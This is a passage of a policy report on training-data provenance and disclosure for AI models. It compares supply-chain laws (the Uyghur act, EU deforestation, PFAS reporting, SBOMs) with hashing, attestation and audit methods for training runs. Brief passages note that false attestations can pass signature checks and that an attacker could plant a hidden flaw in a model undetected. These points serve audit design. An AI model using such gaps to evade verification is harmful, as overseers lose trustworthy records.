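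Customs can detain goods from any country if their materials are tied to Xinjiang at any stage, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* explains. Suppose a factory in Vietnam sews shirts from Chinese cloth, and customs suspects that the cotton grew in Xinjiang. The importer must trace the shirts back through the weaver and the spinning mill to the farm. If the mill did not record which bales went into which yarn, the importer cannot prove where the cotton came from and loses the sale, even if all the cotton came from Brazil.

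By December 2023, customs had stopped 6,315 shipments worth $2.2 billion. It had released 43% of them and refused 40%, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023). In the 2025 fiscal year, customs stopped about 7,325 shipments and released only about 6.5%, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), gives a far higher count of 17,651 shipments detained and 10,959 refused between the start of that fiscal year and April 2026. These shipments were worth about $17,000 on average, compared with $350,000 in the 2023 figures. Customs may have begun to stop many small shipments, or to count them differently. By either law firm's count, most of the detained goods were not admitted.

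Worse records are only one possible explanation for the lower release rate. Customs may also have become better at picking out goods with a real link to Xinjiang, and importers may not bother to defend small consignments. The published figures combine goods that had no link to Xinjiang with goods whose importers overcame the presumption, so readers cannot tell from them which kind of proof succeeds.

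The solar industry's response is better documented. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported in 2023 that several large makers of solar panels had set up separate supply chains for the American market. These used polysilicon, the main raw material, from outside Xinjiang, while the same companies kept using Xinjiang material in panels for other countries. They had created records and dropped suppliers only for American customers, whose government checked where the material came from.

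The act remains in force. The Capitol Forum's *Trump's U.S. Customs Border Patrol Reduced Policing Forced Labor Violations* reports that customs stopped 40% fewer shipments between March and July than in the same months a year earlier. Holland & Knight found that enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year was generally in line with 2025.

A similar presumption for AI might treat any text of unrecorded origin as pirated. This would give developers a strong reason to keep records and remove the advantage of deleting them. An importer that cannot trace a shipment of cotton loses only that shipment and can buy different cotton next time. But a developer that could not trace 1% of its web pages might lose the whole model, because nobody can remove those pages from the weights. The presumption would also count the journalist's article on damp against a developer, even if the journalist had been happy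 for anyone to use it.

A presumption is fairer where an honest company can normally produce the evidence to rebut it. For example, a regulator could presume that a developer obtained a collection of books unlawfully unless the developer produced an invoice or a licence. A developer that had bought the books would usually have one of these.

### Refusing sale without a record of the land

The EU deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. Before a company first sells such goods in the EU, it must establish that they were produced legally and that nobody cleared forest on the land after 2020. It must also collect the coordinates of every plot where the goods were produced and submit a statement to an EU database. Without that information, it may not sell the goods.

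Suppose a coffee exporter buys from 500 farms and has coordinates for 499. Once the beans are mixed, any sack may contain some from the unmapped farm, so an EU importer cannot sell any of the coffee. The exporter can pay someone to map the last farm or stop buying from it. Mapping a small farm may take a few minutes with a phone, but sending somebody to a remote village can cost more than the farmer's beans are worth. Companies bear this cost under the law but can pass it on to the farmer.

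Nobody has yet measured how often that happens, because the regulation has not begun to apply. It was due to apply to larger companies from 30 December 2024, but lawmakers postponed that date by a year, and then by another year to 30 December 2026 (EY, 2026). Small and micro businesses have until 30 June 2027, except for timber products that an older law already covered. The Commission cited the limited capacity of its database as a reason for the latest delay.

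Trellis' *Europe anti-deforestation law delayed* reports that dozens of major companies opposed the law's second postponement. They had probably already paid to trace their suppliers and did not want competitors to avoid that expense.

The EU has also made the duties lighter. Companies further down the chain no longer have to file returns. According to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*, they must keep the details of their suppliers and business customers for five years. Certain producers may give a postal address instead of coordinates, according to Mondaq's *EU Deforestation Regulation Amendments*. An address is easier to supply, but it may identify a farmhouse rather than the deforested field.

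The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and Parliament on the EUDR* (2026) concludes that these changes substantially reduce the administrative burden, but the Commission was assessing its own work before any company had to comply. The Commission published draft changes to the list of covered products at the same time, according to The Brussels Times' *Key products excluded as EU rewrites deforestation law ahead of 2026 rollout*.

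A web address and a plot's coordinates both identify a source that someone else can examine. A coffee buyer who forgot to record a plot in 2021 can usually still find it, and satellites photographed the land before and after the cut-off date. A developer that lost a web address, however, may never find the page again. Web archives keep copies of some websites, but there is no archive of what writers consented to or what a vendor's freelancers did.

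The lighter duty for later companies would suit Tern well. Tern would keep the names of its own customers and the model's maker, and only the maker would have to describe the original training data. An investigator could then follow the chain from one company to the next without relying on Tern to repeat information it cannot check.

### Reporting what a company knows or could find out

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals used in many products, including firefighting foam, waterproof clothing and non-stick pans. Some persist in the environment for a long time, and exposure to some may harm health. In December 2019 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to collect data from every company that had made or imported PFAS since 2011. The companies must report, among other things, which chemicals they handled, in what amounts and for what uses, and how they disposed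 of them.

The TSCA reporting rule for PFAS requires a company to report whatever is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" it. ALL4's *Decoding the New PFAS TSCA Reporting Rule* explains that this covers everything the company possesses or controls, plus whatever a reasonable person in a similar position would be expected to possess, control or know.

Suppose a company imported 20,000 non-stick pans in 2014. If an old email from the factory names the coating, the company knows the chemical's identity. If it has no such email but pan importers normally ask for the specification, it should write to the factory. If the factory has closed and no one else has the recipe, the company can select "not known to or reasonably ascertainable" for the chemical's identity, an option described in NAHB's *EPA TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*. It must still report the number of pans.

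How far a company must go is less clear than the example suggests. Pillsbury's *EPA PFAS Reporting Rule* says that guidance on the phrase is scarce, so businesses have to decide whether a supplier questionnaire is enough or they should test their products, and then document the decision.

The search is expensive even when companies find nothing. In 2021, EPA estimated that the rule would cost industry $10.8 million in total. By the time it adopted the rule in 2023, EPA had more data, including on how many companies import finished goods containing PFAS, and had raised its estimate to $843 million and 11.6 million hours of work, according to its *Toxic Substances Control Act Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023).

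In November 2025 EPA proposed exemptions that would save 10 to 11 million hours, roughly nine tenths of the original estimate. EPA's *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Data Reporting and Recordkeeping* (2025) would exempt imported finished goods, by-products, impurities, research chemicals and mixtures containing less than 0.1% PFAS, among other things. It describes these as activities about which manufacturers are "least likely to know". According to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*, EPA justifies the exemption for imported goods by saying that importers are unlikely to know, or be able to find out, which PFAS those goods contained.

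EPA has a reasonable case for the exemption. Chemical Processing's *Hallelujah, EPA Proposes to Narrow Scope of TSCA Section 8(a)(7)* quotes the agency as saying that the safety sheets and European notifications of those years probably did not reveal PFAS in imported goods. A pan importer could have kept every document it received and still not know whether its pans contained PFAS. But in 2023 EPA said that it knew of no similar source for the data. The exemption would save companies many fruitless searches, but EPA would lose the answers of importers that do know.

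Nobody has yet reported under EPA's PFAS reporting rule. EPA has postponed the start three times because its outdated reporting website could not handle the expected submissions, according to Borst (2026), in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*. In August 2026, a Senate resolution to undo the latest delay failed 48 to 50. Reporting must now begin by 31 January 2027 or 60 days after the revised rule takes effect, whichever is sooner, according to Clifford Chance's *EPA Further Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting Period* (2026). In April, EPA said it planned to finish the revision in 2026 but gave no month (*Update on Reporting Deadline for TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*, 2026). In early December, the consultancy Sagentia Regulatory (2026) still expected reporting to open in early 2027.

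The knowledge standard would carry over to AI better than the rest of the rule. AB 2013 has no such standard, and the EU offers its "best efforts" clause only for older models. Because the PFAS test includes what a similar company would be expected to know, a developer could not avoid answering a question just by deleting its logs. If most developers of its size kept a list of the websites they crawled, a regulator could expect it to have one too. The test would also become stricter as record-keeping improved. But it would do little about records that hardly any developer keeps, since a similar company would not have them either.

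The cost estimates are a reason for caution in deciding who should have to report. EPA's estimate rose 78-fold once it had better data on companies far down the supply chain from the chemical plants. The cost of an AI rule could be underestimated in the same way if the rule applied to everyone who fine-tunes a model, since most models on Hugging Face appear to be derived from others.

### Estimating suppliers' emissions

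California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) requires companies to report an emissions figure even if they have no measurement. It covers US companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state. They must report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, and were due to start reporting "scope 3" emissions in 2027. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along their supply chains and from the use of their products.

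The act tells companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used emissions accounting standard, and expressly accepts industry averages and other generic data for scope 3. The state may not fine a company for a wrong scope 3 figure that it gave in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Until 2030, the state may impose scope 3 penalties only for failing to file. A company therefore faces little legal risk for lacking supplier data, while investors and customers have to rely on a less precise figure.

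The size of the error depends on how much suppliers differ. Making a tonne of steel emits about 1.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide on average worldwide, but about 2.3 tonnes if it is made in a coal-fed blast furnace and 0.7 if it is made by melting scrap in an electric furnace. A manufacturer that buys 1,000 tonnes of steel and uses the average reports 1,900 tonnes of emissions. That is almost three times the true figure if its supplier melts scrap, and 17% too low if the supplier runs a blast furnace.

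Many companies use an even rougher method and multiply what they spent by average emissions per dollar. If the manufacturer switches from blast-furnace steel to steel made from scrap that costs 20% more, its real emissions from steel fall by about 70%, but the estimate rises by 20%.

Errors in emissions estimates partly cancel out when a company has many suppliers. If it buys equal amounts from 100 of them, and each estimate is typically wrong by 50% in a random direction, the total is typically wrong by only 5%. But errors in the same direction do not cancel, so if every estimate is 20% too low, the total is too. Companies also often leave out whole activities, which makes the total too low. Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll (2021) examined technology companies' carbon reports and found that the reports omitted about half of total emissions.

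That evidence comes from reports that companies made before California's duty began. On 9 November 2026, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the scope 3 requirement but let the rest of the reporting go ahead. There is therefore no evidence yet from the act on whether requiring companies to estimate makes them collect better data.

An estimate can replace a missing quantity, such as the energy a training run used or the share of AI-written pages in a dataset, but not a missing name. A developer could not use an industry average to find out who wrote the article on damp or whether she agreed to its use.

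For quantities such as energy use, AI regulators could borrow a requirement from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which asks companies to state what percentage of their scope 3 emissions they calculated from suppliers' data. An AI developer could similarly state how much of its reported energy use was metered. Readers would then know when two similar figures are based on very different evidence.

When the default is an average, a supplier with low emissions has a reason to send its customers real figures, but one with high emissions does better if they use the default. Regulators could change this by setting the default near the worst plausible case. For example, a developer that knew nothing about its data centre might have to assume the 60% overhead of an inefficient building. Any cloud company with a better building would then have a reason to measure its overhead.

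### Marking what is unknown in software

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, including the components of those components. When somebody discovers a security flaw in a component, buyers search their SBOMs for that component and repair or switch off the programs that contain it. A blank in the list is dangerous because a buyer may take it to mean that the program has no further components.

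The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with partner agencies on 29 July 2026, says that if required information is missing, SBOM authors should state whether it is unknown or they are withholding it. If nobody can identify who produced a component, they should mark it as having "unknown provenance". Buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential information.

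The 2021 version also had a provision for "known unknowns", but FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* describes it as applying where an SBOM's author had not listed all of a component's own components. The new provision applies to every required item, such as a component's licence or version number.

Suppose a hospital buys a program with 40 main components. The SBOM lists everything inside 37 of them and marks the contents of the other three as unknown. If someone finds a flaw in a piece of software that the SBOM doesn't list, the hospital can rule out the 37 but still has to ask the makers of the other three. If the SBOM's author had left those three entries blank, the hospital might have concluded that it was safe.

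A list that marks its unknowns can still be wrong. CISA's minimum for SBOMs does not include checks of accuracy or completeness, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. The same article describes a 2023 study that ran six SBOM tools on 26 open-source Java projects and found that they could list different components for the same project. An author using a poor tool may not know that anything is missing, and so would not mark it. A digital signature confirms who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is correct.

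The guidance creates no new legal duties, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027. CISA reports that a growing number of organisations produce and use SBOMs, though it gives no count.

AI disclosures could easily include separate labels for "unknown" and "withheld". Developers could still lie, but they would find it harder to mislead readers without lying. A regulator could check SpacexAI's statement "dates of data collection not known" against the company's files, whereas an empty box makes no claim to check.

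CISA also asks authors to state when in development they produced the list, because someone examining a finished program may see different components from someone with its source code. The same entry would be useful for a training dataset, because a list of websites that a crawler saved as it ran is much better evidence than one that staff reconstructed two years later for a regulator.

CISA's guidance lets a software bill of materials leave out files that are not code, so one for an AI product could satisfy the guidance without listing any training data. Software components usually leave recognisable traces in the finished program that scanning tools can find, an advantage AI auditors lack.

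### How companies and governments responded

Few of these rules have been in force long enough for their effects to be clear, so the table separates what companies have done from what they would probably do.

| Response | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Created records | Solar-panel makers separated materials by origin; more organisations produce SBOMs | Large coffee and cocoa buyers have probably mapped many farms |
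| Dropped suppliers | Solar-panel makers kept Xinjiang material out of panels for the US; metal buyers left central Africa | Some traders will stop buying from farmers without coordinates |
| Reported little | Most conflict-minerals filers that investigated could not determine the origin; technology companies left out about half their emissions | Many PFAS importers would answer "not known" |

The solar companies appear in two rows because the threat of a blocked sale gave them reason to do both. A strict rule that improves records is likely to also make poorly documented suppliers less attractive, including honest ones. Companies have adopted the SBOM guidance without such a threat, probably because software can produce much of the list automatically and buyers use it to find security flaws. A mild rule may be enough when a record is easy to produce and someone needs it.

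Strict rules can also be delayed or weakened before they take effect. The EU postponed and simplified its deforestation regulation before it applied to anyone, and EPA proposed to drop most of the work required by its PFAS rule before receiving any reports. Problems with the government's own database contributed to both decisions. The Uyghur act, which is at least as strict, took effect on time. Customs officers already inspected cargo and had the power to stop it, so they did not have to wait for a new system to collect reports from thousands of companies.

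## Making records while a model is being trained

During training, a developer can record with little effort many of the facts that disclosure laws require, but it often cannot reconstruct them afterwards.

### One training run from start to finish

Suppose Tern trains its letter-writing model again and keeps proper records this time. It first calculates a hash of its 40,000 letters. A hash is a short string of characters that a program derives from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly make two files that have the same hash.

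Tern then removes duplicates and any letters that mention a tenant's health, which leaves 39,000. It logs the version of the filtering program, the settings, how many letters each filter removed, and a hash of the remaining letters. An auditor with access to the original letters could run the same program and should get the same hash.

Next, Tern records the name, version and weight hash of the model it is starting from. The name can be wrong, as it apparently was for the eight models that were listed as descendants of Qwen3-1.7B but seem to have been trained from the base version. A hash would have shown which file their makers used.

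During training, Tern's software logs the settings, the software versions, the number of chips and how long they ran. Eight H100s at half their peak speed would finish the job in about ten minutes, using about 1.4 chip-hours. Tern also labels the job as the final run so that nobody later confuses it with a failed experiment.

When training ends, Tern hashes the finished weights and writes an attestation that links the hashes of the inputs to the hash of the weights. Tern's software then creates a *digital signature* by combining the attestation's hash with a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the attestation and that nobody has altered it since.

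| Step | What Tern saves | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the letters | Hash, dates, customer contracts | Whether the files Tern hands over are the ones it hashed |
| Filtering | Program version, settings, numbers removed, new hash | Whether the same filter gives the same result |
| Choosing a model | Name, version, source, hash of the weights | Whether a downloaded copy matches |
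| Training | Settings, software versions, chip-hours | Whether the cloud company's bill agrees |
| Finishing | Hash of the new weights, signed attestation | Whether the model on sale is the one in the record |

Tern can publish these hashes without revealing its customers' letters. It should publish them promptly, or send them to someone independent, because a signature alone does not prove when Tern made it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) mentions append-only logs, which accept new entries but do not let anyone change old ones. If the hashes were in such a log, Tern could not quietly replace them a year later.

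A developer can also commit to a whole dataset and later reveal only one document. It hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and Radanliev and colleagues use one for the results of a computing job. If a developer published the final hash for a billion documents, it could prove that the journalist's article was among them by producing the article and about 30 other hashes. The journalist would need the developer's cooperation, because she could not use the final hash to search the dataset herself.

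Frontier developers have far more data to hash. Fifteen trillion tokens of English text take up about 60 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second would take 17 hours, and 100 cores would take ten minutes. Keeping an address, a date and a hash for each page would require little storage. At 1,000 tokens a page and 150 bytes a record, the records for 15 billion pages would take up about 2.3 terabytes, or 4% of the size of the text.

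In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo on AI supply chains, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) warn that hashing can be difficult for very large datasets and for collections of documents in a shared repository. If staff keep adding documents to a collection, the developer has to save a fixed copy before it can say which version it used.

### AIBoMGen

Tern wrote its own record, so its readers have to trust Tern. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains the model on the developer's behalf and writes the record itself. The researchers, most of them at Ghent University in Belgium, built the platform as a proof of concept and suggest that a consumer protection agency could back such a service.

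An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings to the platform. The platform trains the model inside a container, a software environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The platform records the input files, the settings, the container's contents, the computing resources used, and the resulting model, test scores and logs.

AIBoMGen then hashes the files and links them in an attestation in the format of in-toto, a tool that records how software is built. It also produces an *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM), which extends a software bill of materials to models and datasets. The platform signs the records with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check them. Users can also upload a downloaded model to see whether its hash matches the record.

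The engineer gives up a lot of freedom in return. AIBoMGen does not accept a developer's own training code, because that code could bypass or falsify the record. The prototype runs only approved procedures in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, for classifying things or predicting numbers, so it could not train Tern's language model.

Producing the bill of materials took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That was 2.9% of the total time for the shortest jobs and 0.17% for the longest. The researchers ran these tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card, so they are poor evidence of the overhead in a data centre. Larger files take longer to hash, and a frontier developer would have to collect logs from thousands of machines.

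There is less evidence on tampering. The researchers write in the paper's summary that AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts", but in their evaluation they do not report how many changes they tried or how many the system caught. Instead, they discuss the kinds of attack they can foresee. The system can plausibly detect changes to a finished file, since the hash would no longer match. But the researchers acknowledge that it would accept a deliberately biased dataset in the correct format. An attacker who stole the private key could also sign false records.

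AIBoMGen covers only the training step and does not yet link one model's record to the next. To trace the merged model Mix back to Base, an investigator would need a record for each step and a way to link the records. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes a framework for passing integrity statements between the separate systems used to prepare datasets, train models and run them.

### Standards, and how many developers use them

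Developers already have file formats for these records. The two main ones, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as software bills of materials and now have fields for models and datasets. Ecma International published CycloneDX as a formal standard in *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). OWASP, the software security foundation behind CycloneDX, announced a version 2.0 for autumn 2026 that records each finding with its evidence and the name of whoever made it. A supplier could state that a dataset has a permissive licence, an auditor could disagree in the same file, and a reader could compare their evidence.

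There is less agreement on what developers should put in these files. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the national cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies, published a list of about 50 items. For each dataset, the list includes a hash, licence, sources, collection method and processing steps. The description of a model should name any earlier model that its developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. The list omits training compute, so a developer following it would have to record chip-hours separately.

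The G7 document tells authors to write "unknown" if a version number is missing or they can't access the model file they need to hash. It gives no such instruction for a dataset's sources. Friedman and Leiserson would fill this gap by recording missing origins as "known unknowns". They also distinguish a dataset's *supplier*, from whom the developer obtained it, from its *origin*, the sources its data came from. Software can record the supplier automatically when a developer adds the dataset, but the origin may be unavailable to anyone further down the chain.

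Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7's list cannot serve as a minimum because it is voluntary. They also object that some items, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. A buyer who asks two suppliers for an AI bill of materials may therefore get files that are hard to compare.

Standards that cover only datasets are also close to completion. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft format for public review in May. The draft builds on an earlier version by the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies. According to OASIS, Hugging Face's model pages have already incorporated that earlier version. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181* (2026) shows that a separate international standard on data provenance had reached its final draft by July.

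Evidence on adoption comes mostly from ordinary software. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received 334 responses to its survey *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). Of the organisations surveyed, 78% had started to adopt software bills of materials (SBOMs), but only 9% had a mature, automated system. Completeness was a barrier for 62%. Adoption is probably less advanced across industry as a whole, since most respondents were large companies and more than 80% were directly affected by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will make SBOMs compulsory.

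AI bills of materials are at an earlier stage. Friedman and Leiserson call their practical use nascent, although they know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce them internally. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much such a document would contain if software filled it in from public information. They generated one for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads.

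Every document had the required fields, but these cover little more than the basic structure needed to identify the model. Information about its limitations, environmental effects and responsible use was often sparse or missing. Software can therefore produce a valid bill of materials for almost any model without collecting much information about it. The results would probably be worse for the other 2.8 million models on the site, which few people download.

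### Why an auditor cannot just repeat the training

An auditor who doubts Tern's record cannot verify it by repeating the training, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of calculation. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, that order changes even on the same machines, because the chips schedule their work differently from one run to the next and the training framework may choose a different method for the same operation. An update to a chip's driver, the software that controls it, can also change the results. A developer can force some calculations into a fixed order, which usually slows them down, but the auditor would still need matching chips and software.

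Repeating a large run would also be expensive. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed about 3.5 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a repeat would cost an auditor $7 million, and the resulting weights would not match the originals.

Smaller training jobs are easier to repeat. Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" for their system, but they tested it mainly on a decision-tree program that predicts cancer outcomes. The result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a language model with billions of weights.

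Nobody can confirm an attestation by repeating the training, so its value depends on who signed it. Suppose Tern trains on its own 39,000 letters and another 1,000 that an employee took from a competitor. If it hashes only the 39,000, it can sign a false attestation that passes every signature check. AIBoMGen would prevent this lie by training only on files it has hashed, but its users would have to trust the platform. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who controlled the training machines could plant a hidden flaw in a model and still produce a valid attestation.

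An honest, complete record can also repeat someone else's mistake. If a developer had trained on Books3 through AIBoMGen, the platform could have proved which file the developer used. The licence entry might still have been the false MIT label, because the procedure doesn't check whether the person who applied that label had the right to do so. Similarly, Tern can record the hash of its starting model correctly and still know nothing about the "curated text" used to train it.

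Such a record becomes more useful if someone later investigates the dataset. If every developer had published the hashes of its training files, investigators could have searched for models trained on the abuse images in LAION-5B. They would have needed a hash for each image, not just one for the whole collection, because developers downloaded the images at different times, after different links had died, and ended up with different collections.

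### Secure hardware and statistical checks

Evidence about training depends less on the developer's honesty if the chips produce it. A *trusted execution environment* runs a program in an isolated part of a computer, where even the machine's owner should not be able to interfere with it. The hardware can sign a statement of which program it ran, using a key that the owner cannot extract.

Vandendriessche and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. Atlas uses Intel's protected environments and writes each training step to a log that nobody can alter. Laminator produces signed cards about a model's training and behaviour. AICert uses a security chip that checks what software a computer starts with, and ties the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights. AICert supports fine-tuning, but only in a container its makers have prepared.

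These systems could stop Tern from leaving 1,000 letters out of its attestation if the protected program hashes everything it reads. But they add cost and tie developers to particular hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's protected environments. Vandendriessche and colleagues raise these objections partly to explain why they built AIBoMGen without such hardware, though they hope to add it later. A secure chip also cannot verify who wrote a letter or whether the writer agreed to its use.

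Statistical checks allow for differences between honest runs. The auditor measures how much honest runs usually differ, then checks whether the developer's result falls within that range. To save money, the auditor could repeat only some of the short stretches of training between saved copies of the model's weights. If a run had 100 stretches and the developer falsified ten, repeating 20 at random would give a 90% chance of including at least one false stretch, for about a fifth of the cost of the whole run.

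The auditor would still have to recognise the false stretch. If honest repeats of the training end with an average prediction error between 2.01 and 2.03, a developer's figure of 2.10 would be suspicious. Training on a completely different dataset might produce a gap that large, but leaving one newspaper out of a dataset of trillions of words almost certainly would not. This check is therefore better suited to catching a fabricated run than an undisclosed source.

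In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus wrote that secure hardware and statistical checks were both promising, but that neither yet existed at the scale of frontier training. A frontier run may use 100,000 chips, and a hardware-based proof would have to cover every chip and the connections between them.

They think it is more practical to split the work into steps. Preparing the data, converting the finished model to another file format and rounding its weights to save memory can all give the same result each time, so an auditor can check them with ordinary hashes. Only the training then has to rely on an attestation. For a frontier model, the auditor still has to trust the developer, or whoever runs its machines, about the most expensive step.

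## What disclosure rules for frontier models could realistically require

Frontier developers can keep good records of future models at little cost. Lawmakers still have to decide how much of those records developers should hand over, who should see them, and what should happen when parts are missing.

### Listing every copyrighted work

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and copyright by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* (2026). The preamble to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content" used in training. The resolution is not binding, but in it Parliament asks the Commission to propose new rules.

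The best argument for requiring a list of training texts is that the developer has a writer's work and the writer doesn't know that it does. A journalist cannot ask for a fee, or sue, unless she finds out who used her article. Testing the model gives her weak evidence, whereas the developer could search its files for the article.

But to list works, a developer must know which of its texts are protected by copyright and which work each text belongs to. Copyright arises without registration, as the European Parliament acknowledges in the same preamble, so there is no complete register to check the data against. A developer could list files instead, since the address, date and hash of each page take up little storage. But if its software had kept the property-advice site's copy of the article, the journalist would find neither her name nor her newspaper on the list. SCL's *MEPs issue report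 on copyright and AI*, from a British society for technology lawyers, says the Parliament's demand "doesn't sound entirely realistic".

The Parliament's formal requests to the Commission are milder than its preamble. In them, the Parliament mentions "source documentation" instead of an itemised list, and suggests that developers could give the documentation to a trusted intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office. This would reveal much less to competitors than publishing it.

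The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, mostly avoids the problem of the missing register by covering only works registered with the US Copyright Office and certain old sound recordings. At least 30 days before releasing a model or using it commercially, a developer would have to file a summary of each such work in its training data. The Copyright Office would put the summaries in a public database. The Writers Guild of America West and ASCAP, which represents songwriters and composers, support the bill, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

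Matching training data to the register would still be difficult because the register identifies works by details such as title and author, which text-extraction software often removes. Rights holders could supply hashes or digital copies for comparison, but the bill does not provide for that. The bill would also leave out the journalist's article unless someone had registered it.

### Summarising what the developer has

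If developers must describe their training data, they prefer to do so in general terms. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI. That concern is reasonable for a private collection that a developer paid to create, but it is a poor reason not to name Common Crawl, which competitors already know about.

The practical argument for a summary is that a company can answer truthfully only from information it has or can obtain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) takes roughly this approach. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, would require a summary of data sources, a broad description of the data's size and composition, and information on computing power. Companies could redact details for security reasons or to comply with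 federal law, but would have to identify and justify each redaction.

However, if a summary only has to cover the records a developer has, developers can disclose less by keeping fewer records. The Knight Institute argues in a brief supporting California's law, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large technology companies act as gatekeepers of information about their systems. They would remain gatekeepers if their summaries covered only the records they chose to keep.

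### Showing the records in confidence

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work obtain a subpoena from a court clerk. The developer would have to give her copies of her works that it used, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which ones it used. She could not ask about other people's works and would have to keep the records confidential. According to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026), the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild endorse the bill.

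This would suit the journalist, because she would supply the text and the developer would only have to search for it, without needing to know who wrote anything else. But if 100,000 writers asked and each search took an employee an hour, the work would take one person about 55 years. A searchable index would make it manageable. Requiring "certainty" may also be unrealistic if a developer finds the article in its original crawl but no longer knows whether its filters removed it before training.

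The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in urging Senate leaders to require independent audits of AI models. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. Their letter was about dangerous models, but the argument applies equally to training records.

If access is confidential, everyone else has to trust the person who saw the files, so customers and researchers would still need a public summary.

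### Asking who will use the answer

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandatory disclosure usually fails. As Shen and colleagues summarise their argument, most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information they receive. Federal home loans in the United States involve 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to stop predatory lending. Before a legislature requires another AI summary, critics who take this view can reasonably ask who would read it.

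Shen and colleagues argue that disclosures should be written for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can interpret them, and that lawmakers should match each item to a purpose. Someone checking whether data workers were paid fairly, for example, needs supply-chain records. Some items that laws already require have no obvious use. California requires disclosure of the number of data points, but that number alone helps very few readers decide anything.

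Court rulings may also change which records are useful. In March 2026 the White House said it believed that training on copyrighted material was lawful but that the courts should decide, according to Giella. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence. If the courts agree that such training is lawful, a list of the works used would help fewer writers sue. Records of how developers obtained their copies, such as invoices or download logs, would still matter and could decide a case that a list could not. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* describes a 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, whereas acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not.

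| Proposal | What developers would provide | Who would see it | Consequence of not providing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution | A list of works, or source documentation | Possibly an EU office | Courts presume that the developer used protected works |
| CLEAR Act | A summary of each registered work | Everyone | At least $5,000 per missing notice, up to $2.5 million a year |
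| TRAIN Act | Copies or records of one owner's works | The owner, in confidence | Courts presume that the developer copied the work |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | A summary of data, computing power and testing | Everyone, with some details only for the FTC | FTC penalties |

The American bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic and two Republican senators announced another bill in September that would also have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

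### Giving each question to whoever can answer it

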